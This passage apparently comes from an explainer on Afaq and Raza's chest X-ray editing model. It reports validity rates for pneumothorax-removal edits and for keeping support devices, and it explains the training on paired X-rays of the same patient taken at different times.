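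With the full method, 170 of 182 edits to remove a pneumothorax were valid (93.4%). Across all six findings, 476 of the 480 X-rays with a support device kept it. Afaq and Raza do not report how often drains were kept when the editor removed a pneumothorax, which is the combination that matters most here.

The training data may matter as much as the gate or the mask. Afaq and Raza trained on pairs of real X-rays of the same patient taken at different times. They chose pairs in which the requested finding had changed and the records showed no new unrelated finding or change of device. For example, a pair taken before and after a lung expanded, with the same drain in place, shows the model a lung recovering while the drain stays, which a collection of separate X-rays almost never does. The pairs are imperfect, because the patient may have moved or breathed differently, and the records may omit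 a change.
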